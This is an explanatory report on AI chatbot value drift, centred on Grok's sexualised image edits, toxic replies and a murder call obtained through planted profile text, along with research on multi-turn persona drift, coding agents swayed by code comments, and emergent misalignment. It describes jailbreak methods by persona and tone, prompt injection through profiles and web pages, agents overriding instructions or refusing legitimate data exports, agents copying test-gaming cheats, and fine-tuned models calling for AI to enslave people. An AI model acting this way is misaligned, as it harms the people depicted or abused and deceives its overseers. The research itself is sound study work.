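Filtering is difficult because many requests look harmless without the photograph they refer to. Users asked for a different outfit, a changed pose or a more transparent fabric, sometimes over several turns. The Delft researchers therefore want platforms to check the whole conversation, including its images, before Grok posts a result. About 86% of the cases targeted a single person, and about 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. The researchers also estimated that 23% were private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because their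 model assigned people to the right public role only 52% of the time.

### Regulators and courts

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The law also lets researchers apply for public data to study those risks. The Delft team had applied for data on Grok in late 2025, but X refused. The researchers then collected the data through ten of their own accounts. They admit this probably broke X's rules.

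In the United States, police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Many people sued xAI, arguing that it was liable for images its chatbot created. Masnick and Bode's blog reported that xAI sued a user in July 2026.

In its lawsuit, xAI blames the person who typed the request, while the plaintiffs suing xAI blame the company for building the tool and publishing the result through its own account. Both the user and the company can be at fault, as with Tay. But Microsoft could at least say that it had failed to foresee the attack on Tay, whereas xAI kept offering image editing after the problem was public knowledge.

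IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June 2026 found Grok still hosting explicit AI-generated pictures of famous women. The state of New Mexico then sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the state's allegations that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. If New Mexico can prove that staff gave these warnings, xAI will find it hard to argue that it didn't expect users to misuse Grok.

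### Offensive text on request

In March 2026 Grok wrote racist and offensive replies when users asked for them, which required no new feature. Migliarini and colleagues had already found two ways users got toxic replies from Grok in 2025, neither of which took technical skill.

One way to get harmful replies from Grok was to give it a persona. In one example, a politician had posted condolences after deadly rains in Nepal, and a user asked Grok to translate the message in the voice of a well-known rapper, with added swearing. Grok did so, turning the condolences into a crude joke. It followed the persona as an instruction about style, although it would normally have avoided such language.

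The other way to get such replies from Grok was to swear at it. When one user abused Grok with profanity and a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, Grok gave a correct explanation full of swear words. The user had not asked for that tone, but Grok copied it from the conversation, much as it did in July 2025 when xAI's old instructions told it to reflect the tone of a post. One of the insulting replies in Migliarini and colleagues' collection gives the current date as 17 March 2025, so Grok was already abusing people almost four months before xAI accidentally activated those instructions. However, xAI described the instructions as old, so it may have been using them deliberately that spring.

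Migliarini and colleagues call Grok's safeguards "shallow", a term from research on safety training that affects little more than the first few words of a reply. They found no case of Grok complying with a blunt request for dangerous help, such as bomb-making instructions. Grok seems to have detected harmful subjects more reliably than harmful styles.

### Text planted in profiles

On 11 August 2026, Grok posted a call to assassinate Elon Musk and a baseless accusation that he viewed child sexual abuse material. Users had put these sentences in their X profiles and then asked Grok to repeat the profile text, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

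When people asked Grok to explain itself, it blamed prompt injection and called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's (2026) summary of Futurism's coverage. News reports, including IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), repeated the phrase "prompt injection". But a chatbot usually has no access to the causes of its earlier replies. Grok may have produced a plausible explanation from the posts it was given, so its statement should not count as an admission by xAI.

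The label "prompt injection" also fits poorly, because in a prompt injection the model follows instructions from someone other than its user or operator. Here the people who wrote the profiles apparently also asked Grok to read them out, so Grok did what its user wanted. The method is closer to the "repeat after me" command that Twitter users found in Tay ten years earlier.

xAI had reason to think about profiles long before August. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report on Grok, which Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, summarised. Rehberger had found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a web page or post that took effect only for one named person, or only for people in one country, while everyone else got a normal answer. Rehberger answered xAI's questions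 about these problems for several weeks, but xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a label for reports that need no repair.

Rehberger's warning was about using profile details to choose a victim, which is not exactly the August trick, and Grok's design may have changed in the 20 months between. Still, people choose their own names on X, so xAI was placing text written by users among its own instructions, where a model is most likely to follow it. A company that took the report seriously would probably have reviewed everything else Grok read from profiles.

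An output filter could also have stopped the August posts. xAI had announced one in July 2025 but described it as a ban on hate speech. A filter built to detect attacks on groups may miss a call to kill one named man.

### Large samples of Grok's replies

All these episodes became news because people noticed and shared bad replies, so the news coverage doesn't show how many replies were harmless. Migliarini and colleagues tried to measure this with GrokSet, their collection of 182,707 public threads containing about 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025. They searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks, took up to 300 conversations from each block in most months, and followed each thread back to recover the posts Grok was answering.

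They then ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a set of classifiers that score text for different kinds of toxicity. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%. Three of the researchers read all of these and found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. Most cases followed one of the two patterns already described, in which the user requested a persona or wrote in a hostile tone.

| Label | Replies |
|---|---|
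| Obscene | 150 |
| Toxic, with no more specific label | 117 |
| Insult | 63 |
| Sexually explicit | 36 |
| Severe toxicity, threat or identity attack | 0 |

Many of these replies were vulgar but not hateful. The condolence message with added swearing counts as a failure, although it did far less harm than a polite paragraph spreading a false claim about genocide. Detoxify would probably not have flagged such a paragraph. The 0.09% figure therefore measures how often the chatbot used toxic language, which is only part of what made Grok a scandal.

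At a rate of 0.09%, a chatbot that wrote a million replies a day would produce 900 toxic ones, or one every 96 seconds. That volume is realistic. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok answered about 62% of such posts over three months. Together these figures suggest about 630,000 replies a day, of which some 570 would be toxic at GrokSet's rate.

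### Why the true rate is probably higher

GrokSet covers July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and attacked Jews, but none of its replies are labelled as identity attacks, meaning abuse aimed at a religious, racial or other group. Migliarini and colleagues say X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, so they call their rate a conservative lower bound. NPR reported at the time that many of Grok's July posts had disappeared.

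Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 interactions with Grok between August and November 2025, shortly after Grok had posted each reply, and looked for the replies again 48 hours later. About 15% were no longer retrievable. Most of the missing replies they checked had disappeared along with the user's request, so users had probably deleted many of them for ordinary reasons. But people may be especially likely to delete a request that produced something shameful.

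The sampling also made a short outbreak easy to miss. In July and the first week of August, Migliarini and colleagues halved their target to about 150 conversations per six-hour block while they adjusted their software. xAI's old instructions were live for about 16 hours, in which the researchers would have collected roughly 400 conversations. Suppose Grok wrote 400,000 replies in those hours and 1,000 were hateful. A random sample of 400 would contain one hateful reply on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. With the usual 800 conversations, only about one sample in seven would contain none. Halving the sample also gives a bad month less weight in the overall figure, although it does not by itself lower the measured rate for July.

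The labelling method also had gaps. The researchers looked for a more specific label only if Detoxify gave a reply a toxicity score above 0.90. They checked the labels in a fixed order and kept the first that fitted. Obscenity came before identity attack, so an antisemitic reply full of swear words could have appeared in the table only as obscene. A hateful hint without swear words, like the stock phrase Grok used about a Jewish surname, might not have reached the threshold. The classifiers covered only seven languages and did not judge images.

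Migliarini and colleagues found conversations through Grok's own replies, and they warn that this may have favoured busy or controversial threads, where toxic language is more likely. The rate is therefore a lower bound for the threads they collected, but it could be higher than the rate across everything Grok wrote.

### Comparing rates

*Asking Grok* sorted 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 by what the user wanted, and put 0.4% of the requests in a harassment category. That is more than four times GrokSet's share of toxic replies, but the difference doesn't show that Grok refused most harassing requests, because the category included insults aimed at Grok itself, which it could answer politely without refusing anything. The study also left out every pair in which either post was no longer available.

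| Sample | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Migliarini and colleagues | Toxic replies, out of all Grok's replies | 0.09% |
| *Asking Grok* | Harassing requests, out of all requests | 0.4% |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | Sexualised images of real people, out of conversations where Grok made an image | 2.94% to 3.05% |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | The same images, out of all conversations collected | about 0.07% |

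The last two rows describe the same 1,500 or so conversations. A company could reassure the public by citing the smaller figure rather than the larger one a critic might choose. The larger figure is more useful to engineers because it measures how often using the image tool causes harm, and it does not fall when more people ask Grok about unrelated topics such as football.

The image study has no comparable data from before X's restrictions, so it cannot show whether the restrictions worked. A rough calculation suggests that the abuse had fallen a great deal by the time of the study. There were about 41 confirmed cases a day in a sample of about 55,000 conversations. If Grok was still answering about 630,000 posts a day, there would have been around 470 cases a day across X, compared with the thousands an hour that Bloomberg reported in January. The two counts may define such images differently,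 and Grok's traffic in 2026 is uncertain, but even with ten times the traffic, the estimate would be far below Bloomberg's figure. The calculation also excludes private use of Grok, where some of the abuse may have moved.

### Rare failures and public scandals

A chatbot can cause a serious scandal in one day and still have a very low average rate of harmful replies, because the average includes many ordinary days. If Grok wrote half a million replies a day for seven months, 1,000 hateful replies in July would add only about 0.001 percentage points to its rate for the period. xAI could publish an accurate safety figure for 2025 that didn't reveal the outbreak. An operator has to track the rate hour by hour, and count the worst categories separately from swearing, to detect such a failure.

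Most bad replies also go unnoticed. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. In *Asking Grok*, 76.8% of users called on Grok only once during the study period. At GrokSet's rate, a single reply has about a one in 1,100 chance of being toxic, so almost none of these users would have had reason to complain. The public learns about the exceptions through screenshots, and journalists rightly look for the worst ones.

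The large samples measure how often Grok gives harmful replies, but not how severe the harm is. The average is irrelevant to a person whose photograph Grok has altered. The number of views is also a poor measure of the harm, since a picture that only 20 people see may still reach the victim's colleagues or classmates.

### Whether obedience is value drift

Value drift requires a change after release, and nothing suggests that Grok's values changed on 11 August 2026. Users found a new way to make it copy text, which would probably have worked a week earlier too. The image edits of December 2025 did follow a change, but in Grok's abilities. xAI gave a compliant chatbot a tool that let it do much more damage by complying with requests.

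One could object that obedience is itself a value, since a chatbot that undresses a stranger in an image at a user's request puts the user's wish above the stranger's interests, whether or not anyone intended it to. This is a good reason to hold xAI responsible, but it describes a persistent fault rather than a gradual change. Musk complained of this fault in July 2025 and said it was "being addressed", PolitiFact reported, but thirteen months later Grok complied with a request to publish a call for Musk's murder.

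Copying a user's tone is different from following a request. The user who swore at Grok about the boiling water wanted an explanation and did not ask for profanity, so the text in the thread had caused a mild, context-bound change in how Grok spoke. The rapper's translation involved no drift, because the user had asked for it.

A chatbot can also become more or less willing to carry out the same request over time. Counting harmful replies will not reveal this change, because the count also depends on how many harmful requests users make. Suppose that users make 1,000 harmful requests in one month and Grok carries out 60% of them, producing 600 harmful replies. After bad publicity, users make only 400 such requests the next month, and Grok carries out 75%. The number of harmful replies falls to 300, and the operator may announce an improvement even though its chatbot has become more compliant.

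None of the large samples can separate these effects. The Delft researchers, for example, selected conversations in which Grok had made an image, which excludes refusals. A better test would be to send Grok the same harmful requests every week, along with harmless ones to check that it was not refusing everything, and record how often it complied. A sudden rise in compliance with the harmful requests would show drift even if no user had yet taken advantage of it.

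## Experiments on whether a model's expressed values hold in use

Outsiders could rarely repeat the failures of Bing Chat or Grok with one thing changed, because they did not have the full text given to the model. Researchers running an experiment have that text, so they can keep a model's weights fixed, change only its context, and measure how much the values expressed in its replies change.

### Ten turns of pressure

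Liscio and colleagues, whose simulated users reversed one of a model's leanings but not another, needed a way to describe a whole conversation. After each reply they applied a probe, a simple formula trained to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly a text expresses each of ten values. Subtracting the score for one value from the score for its rival gave the model's leaning at that turn, *A*. For independence against security, a positive *A* means a leaning towards independence. Two measures summarise a conversation of *T* turns:

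average shift = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₜ) / *T*, where *A*ₜ is the leaning at the last turn

net drift = *A*ₜ − *A*₁

The "average shift" is an average level, so it shows a shift only in comparison with the same model's average when nobody pushes it. For example, a model that starts at 2.0 and then stays at 0.2 for nine turns has an average of 0.38 and a net drift of −1.8. A model that stays at 0.38 throughout has the same average but no drift.

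The researchers tested Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models in ten invented situations. In some conversations they also steered the model towards a value without retraining it, either through the system prompt or by adding numbers to its internal activity. In 39 of 48 comparisons where the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the average was closer to the value the model already preferred.

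Some scores fell quickly, which these averages don't show. Qwen, told to favour independence while the user argued for security, scored 2.10 on the first turn but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards. A steered value can reverse even when nobody argues against it. When the system prompt and the user both favoured power, the smaller Llama model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it leaned towards concern for everyone's welfare again.

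A likely reason is that the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes the change to "attention decay", in which a model draws less on its system prompt as a conversation continues. As the instruction loses influence, the model returns to the leaning it had from training, and a user who argues against the instruction can speed this up. Steering through internal activity does not fade in the same way, because the program applies it again to every reply. It reversed less often, but steering in some directions ruined the text. In one condition, the smaller Llama model repeated itself and its coherence score fell from 93 out of 100 to about 25.

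Qwen's leaning towards independence also fell, by 0.87, when nobody pushed either side. The researchers had written the user's first message, which may partly explain the high opening scores. They also trained the probe on separate texts and did not check its readings of these conversations against people's judgements.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for signs of a chatbot's default persona, a helpful assistant, inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role it managed to play. They also averaged its activity when it answered as its default persona. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the default persona gave a direction in the model's internal activity, which they named the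 Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how closely the model's activity resembles its default persona. Consultants and reviewers were close to the assistant, while ghosts and bards were far from it.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the default persona during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature tended to come before replies far from the assistant end. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near that end. Bing Chat's long session with Roose fits this pattern, since he asked about its hidden self, and it gave sensible advice when he later asked about rakes.

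The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message affects the model's position more than its previous position does. This counts against the idea that the length of a conversation alone weakens a persona. But users write their messages in response to what came before, so a long conversation can still lead to messages that a short one would not.

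Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The further its first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Movement along the axis is not harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon.

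To limit the movement, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis, *τ*. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer and *v* is the axis, the program calculates:

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(position of *h* along *v* − *τ*, 0)

If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the program adds 2 units of *v* to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. Lu and colleagues set *τ* close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

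The team tested capping with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, the models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of such prompts, so they would still do so for more than a quarter with it. The team chose the cap's settings using these tests, so the results may look better than they would on new ones. None of the tests measured whether the cap made the models worse at writing fiction or playing harmless characters.

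The evidence that capping helps when a model drifts without a deliberate attack is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality, although the user's family was worried. When the researchers sent the same messages to the capped model, it replied more cautiously. The users in these experiments were simulated or acting a part, and none of the models was a leading commercial one.

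Such readings could also help users, who may not notice drift if a chatbot's tone stays the same. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) displayed a model's internal readings for six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity, beside the chat window. In a trial with 246 people, the display modestly improved how well they predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour, and a version that updated at every turn worked better than a fixed one.

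### Coding agents and persuasive comments

Coding agents read a project's files as well as the user's messages, so anyone who can edit those files can add to what the agent reads. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments in the code could make an agent disobey its system prompt. In one experiment, the system prompt required the agent to export raw customer records, while the comments contained warnings about privacy law. In another version, the agent had to anonymize the records, and the comments contained arguments that this made the data less useful. Further experiments set convenience and efficiency against security.

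GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each completed 12 tasks per run, with ten runs per condition. A program searched their code for signs that they had broken the instruction, such as the setting that switched anonymity on or off.

The drift varied by model and by the values in conflict. GPT-5 mini exported raw records as instructed when there were no comments, but almost always refused when comments appealed to privacy. It at first followed an instruction to put efficiency before security, but by the ninth task it broke that instruction in all ten runs. Haiku 4.5 also drifted in response to arguments for privacy and for security over convenience, but its behavior hardly changed when the choice was between efficiency and security. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction on privacy. It was instructed to anonymize personal data, but exported the data in full in response to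 the comments.

A model's concern for safety can make it easier to manipulate. Many engineers would approve of an agent that refuses to write passwords into its code, but an attacker could exploit the same caution by inventing a security notice to stop the agent from following legitimate instructions.

The scoring could count incompetence as drift, because an agent that forgot to include a required password was scored as breaking the instruction. Saebo and colleagues therefore asked another model to look for deliberate violations. In the convenience experiment without comments, it did not confirm that the apparent violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 were deliberate, so they were probably mistakes. The projects were also small, and every conflict involved security or privacy.

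### The same questions for 30 days

Users of commercial chatbots cannot keep a model's weights fixed or tell whether they have changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested chatbots under these conditions by asking them the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the last at two effort levels. They scored 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Each run used a new temporary chat.

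The longest gap that Vasilyev compared was 25 days. For the presidential actions, two scores of the same action differed on average as follows:

| Scores compared | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62, but about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88, but 0.38 for the two Opus settings |

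Much of the increase in the difference between scores over 25 days had appeared by the next day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every night but used the same order for both runs on a given day, so this jump probably came from the new order and not from a change of view. Over the following 24 days the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

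Changes to the services had larger effects. On 27 September Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface, and the chatbot's scores then became milder and its stated confidence fell by about a point. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave a neutral score to 8% or 14% of the actions, depending on the effort level, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. On six days Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual and wrote longer comments. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the experiment, so the cause of the extra neutral scores is unknown. Such shifts could come from an operator change or from different weights served under the same name, and an outside observer could not tell which.

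A score for a president's policy also reflects both values and beliefs about what the policy did. Vasilyev used only one English wording for each set of questions, so the small drift does not show that the judgements would stay the same if the questions were reworded.

### Four weeks with one chatbot

Repeated contact with one user could change a chatbot's behavior in ways that tests in new chats would not detect. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited conversations with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. Only the GPT-4.1 data covered repeated contact. They came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

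The researchers used an AI model to sort users' messages by the kind of distress or belief they expressed, and the chatbot's replies by type. They then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. The chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users described inner distress, and by 6.5 points when the distress had an outside cause. After messages about inner distress, the total chance that the chatbot would set a boundary, refer the user elsewhere or push back rose by almost 4 points a week, though pushback accounted for little of that rise.

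Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. A chatbot with a memory may also ask fewer questions because it already has the answers, and the study had no comparison group without memory. The mix of users' message types stayed stable, but people may have revealed more within each type. The AI labeller also found only about a third of the replies that human coders classed as boundary-setting, referral or pushback. If the drift is real, it falls between context-bound and lasting change, like any drift from one user's private memory.

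### Influence between models

A model's context may also include text by other models. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) simulated societies in which about 1,200 personas discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age. Each persona had a profile based on a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and kept summaries of its earlier discussions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Gemma 4 model each played the personas, and another AI model judged which values they expressed.

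By the stricter of two standards, 55% to 68% of personas failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Only 2% to 6% changed noticeably after that. Telling a persona to argue persuasively made failure much more likely. In a smaller test, removing details such as age and nationality raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44% to 71%, so the model's associations with those details may have overridden the assigned values.

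The low drift figure is limited evidence that the personas kept their assigned values. Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its full history, which averaged about six conversations and included those two. That overlap makes later changes harder to detect. A persona that never expressed its assigned values can also score as perfectly stable. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with measuring stability against a model's first replies, since later replies are compared with them even if they were inaccurate.

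Agents that shared their work influenced one another much more in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

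When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which recorded whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Agents apparently treated acceptance as permission, and even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test.

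Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the final figure to 12%.

The effect seemed to depend mostly on having the earlier conversation in context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. However, a team that keeps its record of accepted work could expose new agents to the cheat indefinitely.

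Not every model copied its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### Changed values or sensitivity to wording

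*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as the stable preferences that its judgements reflect across contexts. By that definition, a changed answer may show only that the question did not measure a value. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a long dispute on this point. Some researchers have found consistent preferences, in one case with 97% agreement after they swapped the order of two options. Others have changed models' answers by altering the language, format or order of the questions.

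The order of options seems to affect models' answers more than phrasing does. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), rewording the prompt left most outcomes unchanged, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models agreed with opinions after training on them, and reversing the options reversed the trend in most cases.

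How stable a model's values appear also depends on the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed scores on a values questionnaire by about 9%, but decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. In an example from *STONIC* (2026), the model GLM-4.7 rated one reply highest but chose a different one when the options came in reverse order. Many of these studies also use AI models as judges, which adds further noise. When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had several models rate how strongly a text expressed a value, some gave the same text negative scores and others positive ones. The results were much steadier when the models ranked texts against one another.

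A model's actions, such as exporting private data, are better evidence of its values than its questionnaire answers, so *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures stated beliefs and actions separately. Some of Vaid's experiments kept the cheat identical and changed only the label. The label mattered because of its meaning, which makes Vaid's experiments especially hard to dismiss as a wording effect.

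The agents may still have valued honesty as much as before. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after being told in one sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. They may have concluded that whoever set the task wanted the tests to pass. Similarly, a person who breaks a rule because a manager seems to approve may have changed only their view of what the rule requires. Misunderstanding a rule and not caring about it can produce the same output, but clearer instructions might fix the first and would do less about the second.

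The results from Saebo and colleagues' agents are similarly hard to interpret, because a comment about privacy law could change an agent's beliefs about what was legal as well as the weight it gave to privacy. The experiment also compared runs with persuasive comments only to runs with no comments. Adding runs with equally long comments that made no argument would have shown how much of the drift came from persuasion and how much from the extra text.

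## Experiments on how a small change in training can alter a model's character

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so any fault it introduces lasts. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it had also become hostile on subjects unrelated to code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

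### Insecure code and hostile answers

The training set paired 6,000 coding requests with replies that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm and coherence. Some answers recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave people. Overall, 20% of the answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

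These rates are too high to describe ordinary conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On the team's 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find out which part of the training mattered. In one, models trained on secure code did not become hostile. In another, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same hostility when users asked innocent questions. The insecure-code models could be hostile in response to innocent questions, but usually still refused openly harmful requests.

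In the most informative control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly hostile either, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind a reply matters, since hiding a flaw from the user looks malicious, while providing one on request looks helpful.

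Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later qualified this result in *Conditional misalignment*. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests and asked it the eight questions again, this time inside a note about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of answers were harmful, compared with almost none without the note. For GPT-4o, the figure with the note was only 0.3%. A legitimate reason thus removed the hostility from ordinary conversations, but in GPT-4.1 some of it still appeared when a prompt resembled the training examples.

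### A persona or a narrow habit

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general persona. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning it on code with hidden security flaws makes it more likely to imitate the malicious characters, because they would write such code, and it then shows their other behavior too.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the user asked for flawed code. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant in a conversation is helpful rather than malicious. A helpful assistant hides a flaw in its code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it,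 so the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps rather than calculating odds, but it can push the model in the same direction.

OpenAI researchers looked for such personas inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components called features. They compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then amplified each one in the original model to see which produced harmful answers.

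The most effective feature was normally active in quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their harmful answers. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, these results are stronger evidence than a correlation that it affects behaviour. Several of the other effective features were related to sarcasm.

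Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature made a model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes Roose's guess that Bing Chat drew on science fiction more plausible, though nobody has run the same search on Bing's model.

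*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this some support, since models that behaved better before fine-tuning on insecure code deteriorated more. But erosion cannot be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a model that had gone through only the first stage of training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

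A third group, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), objects to the idea of a general evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting training examples in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, reduced the rate of harmful answers by an average of 52.5%.

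When Li and colleagues told the original models to be evil, harm showed no such relation to distance on average. They conclude that fine-tuning does not work by switching the model to an evil persona. However, the correlation varied widely among the instructed models, from −0.66 to +0.69. An instruction also applies equally to every prompt, whereas fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly in contexts like the training examples. The evidence therefore counts against a persona that takes over everywhere, but not against one that appears more readily in some conversations.

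### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) offers a simpler way to find a trait than searching through millions of features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. For cruelty, for example, the researchers would run a model with system prompts that call for cruelty and again with prompts that call for kindness, then subtract one average from the other:

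*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result, *v*, is a direction like the Assistant Axis. To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of it to the activity *h* while the model writes:

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an operator can switch it off.

Developers can also use the cruelty direction to check training data. If the replies in a dataset lie further along it than the model's own replies to the same prompts, training on that dataset will probably make the model crueller. This comparison can expose examples that look harmless to a reader or pass a toxicity filter, such as bad advice in polite language.

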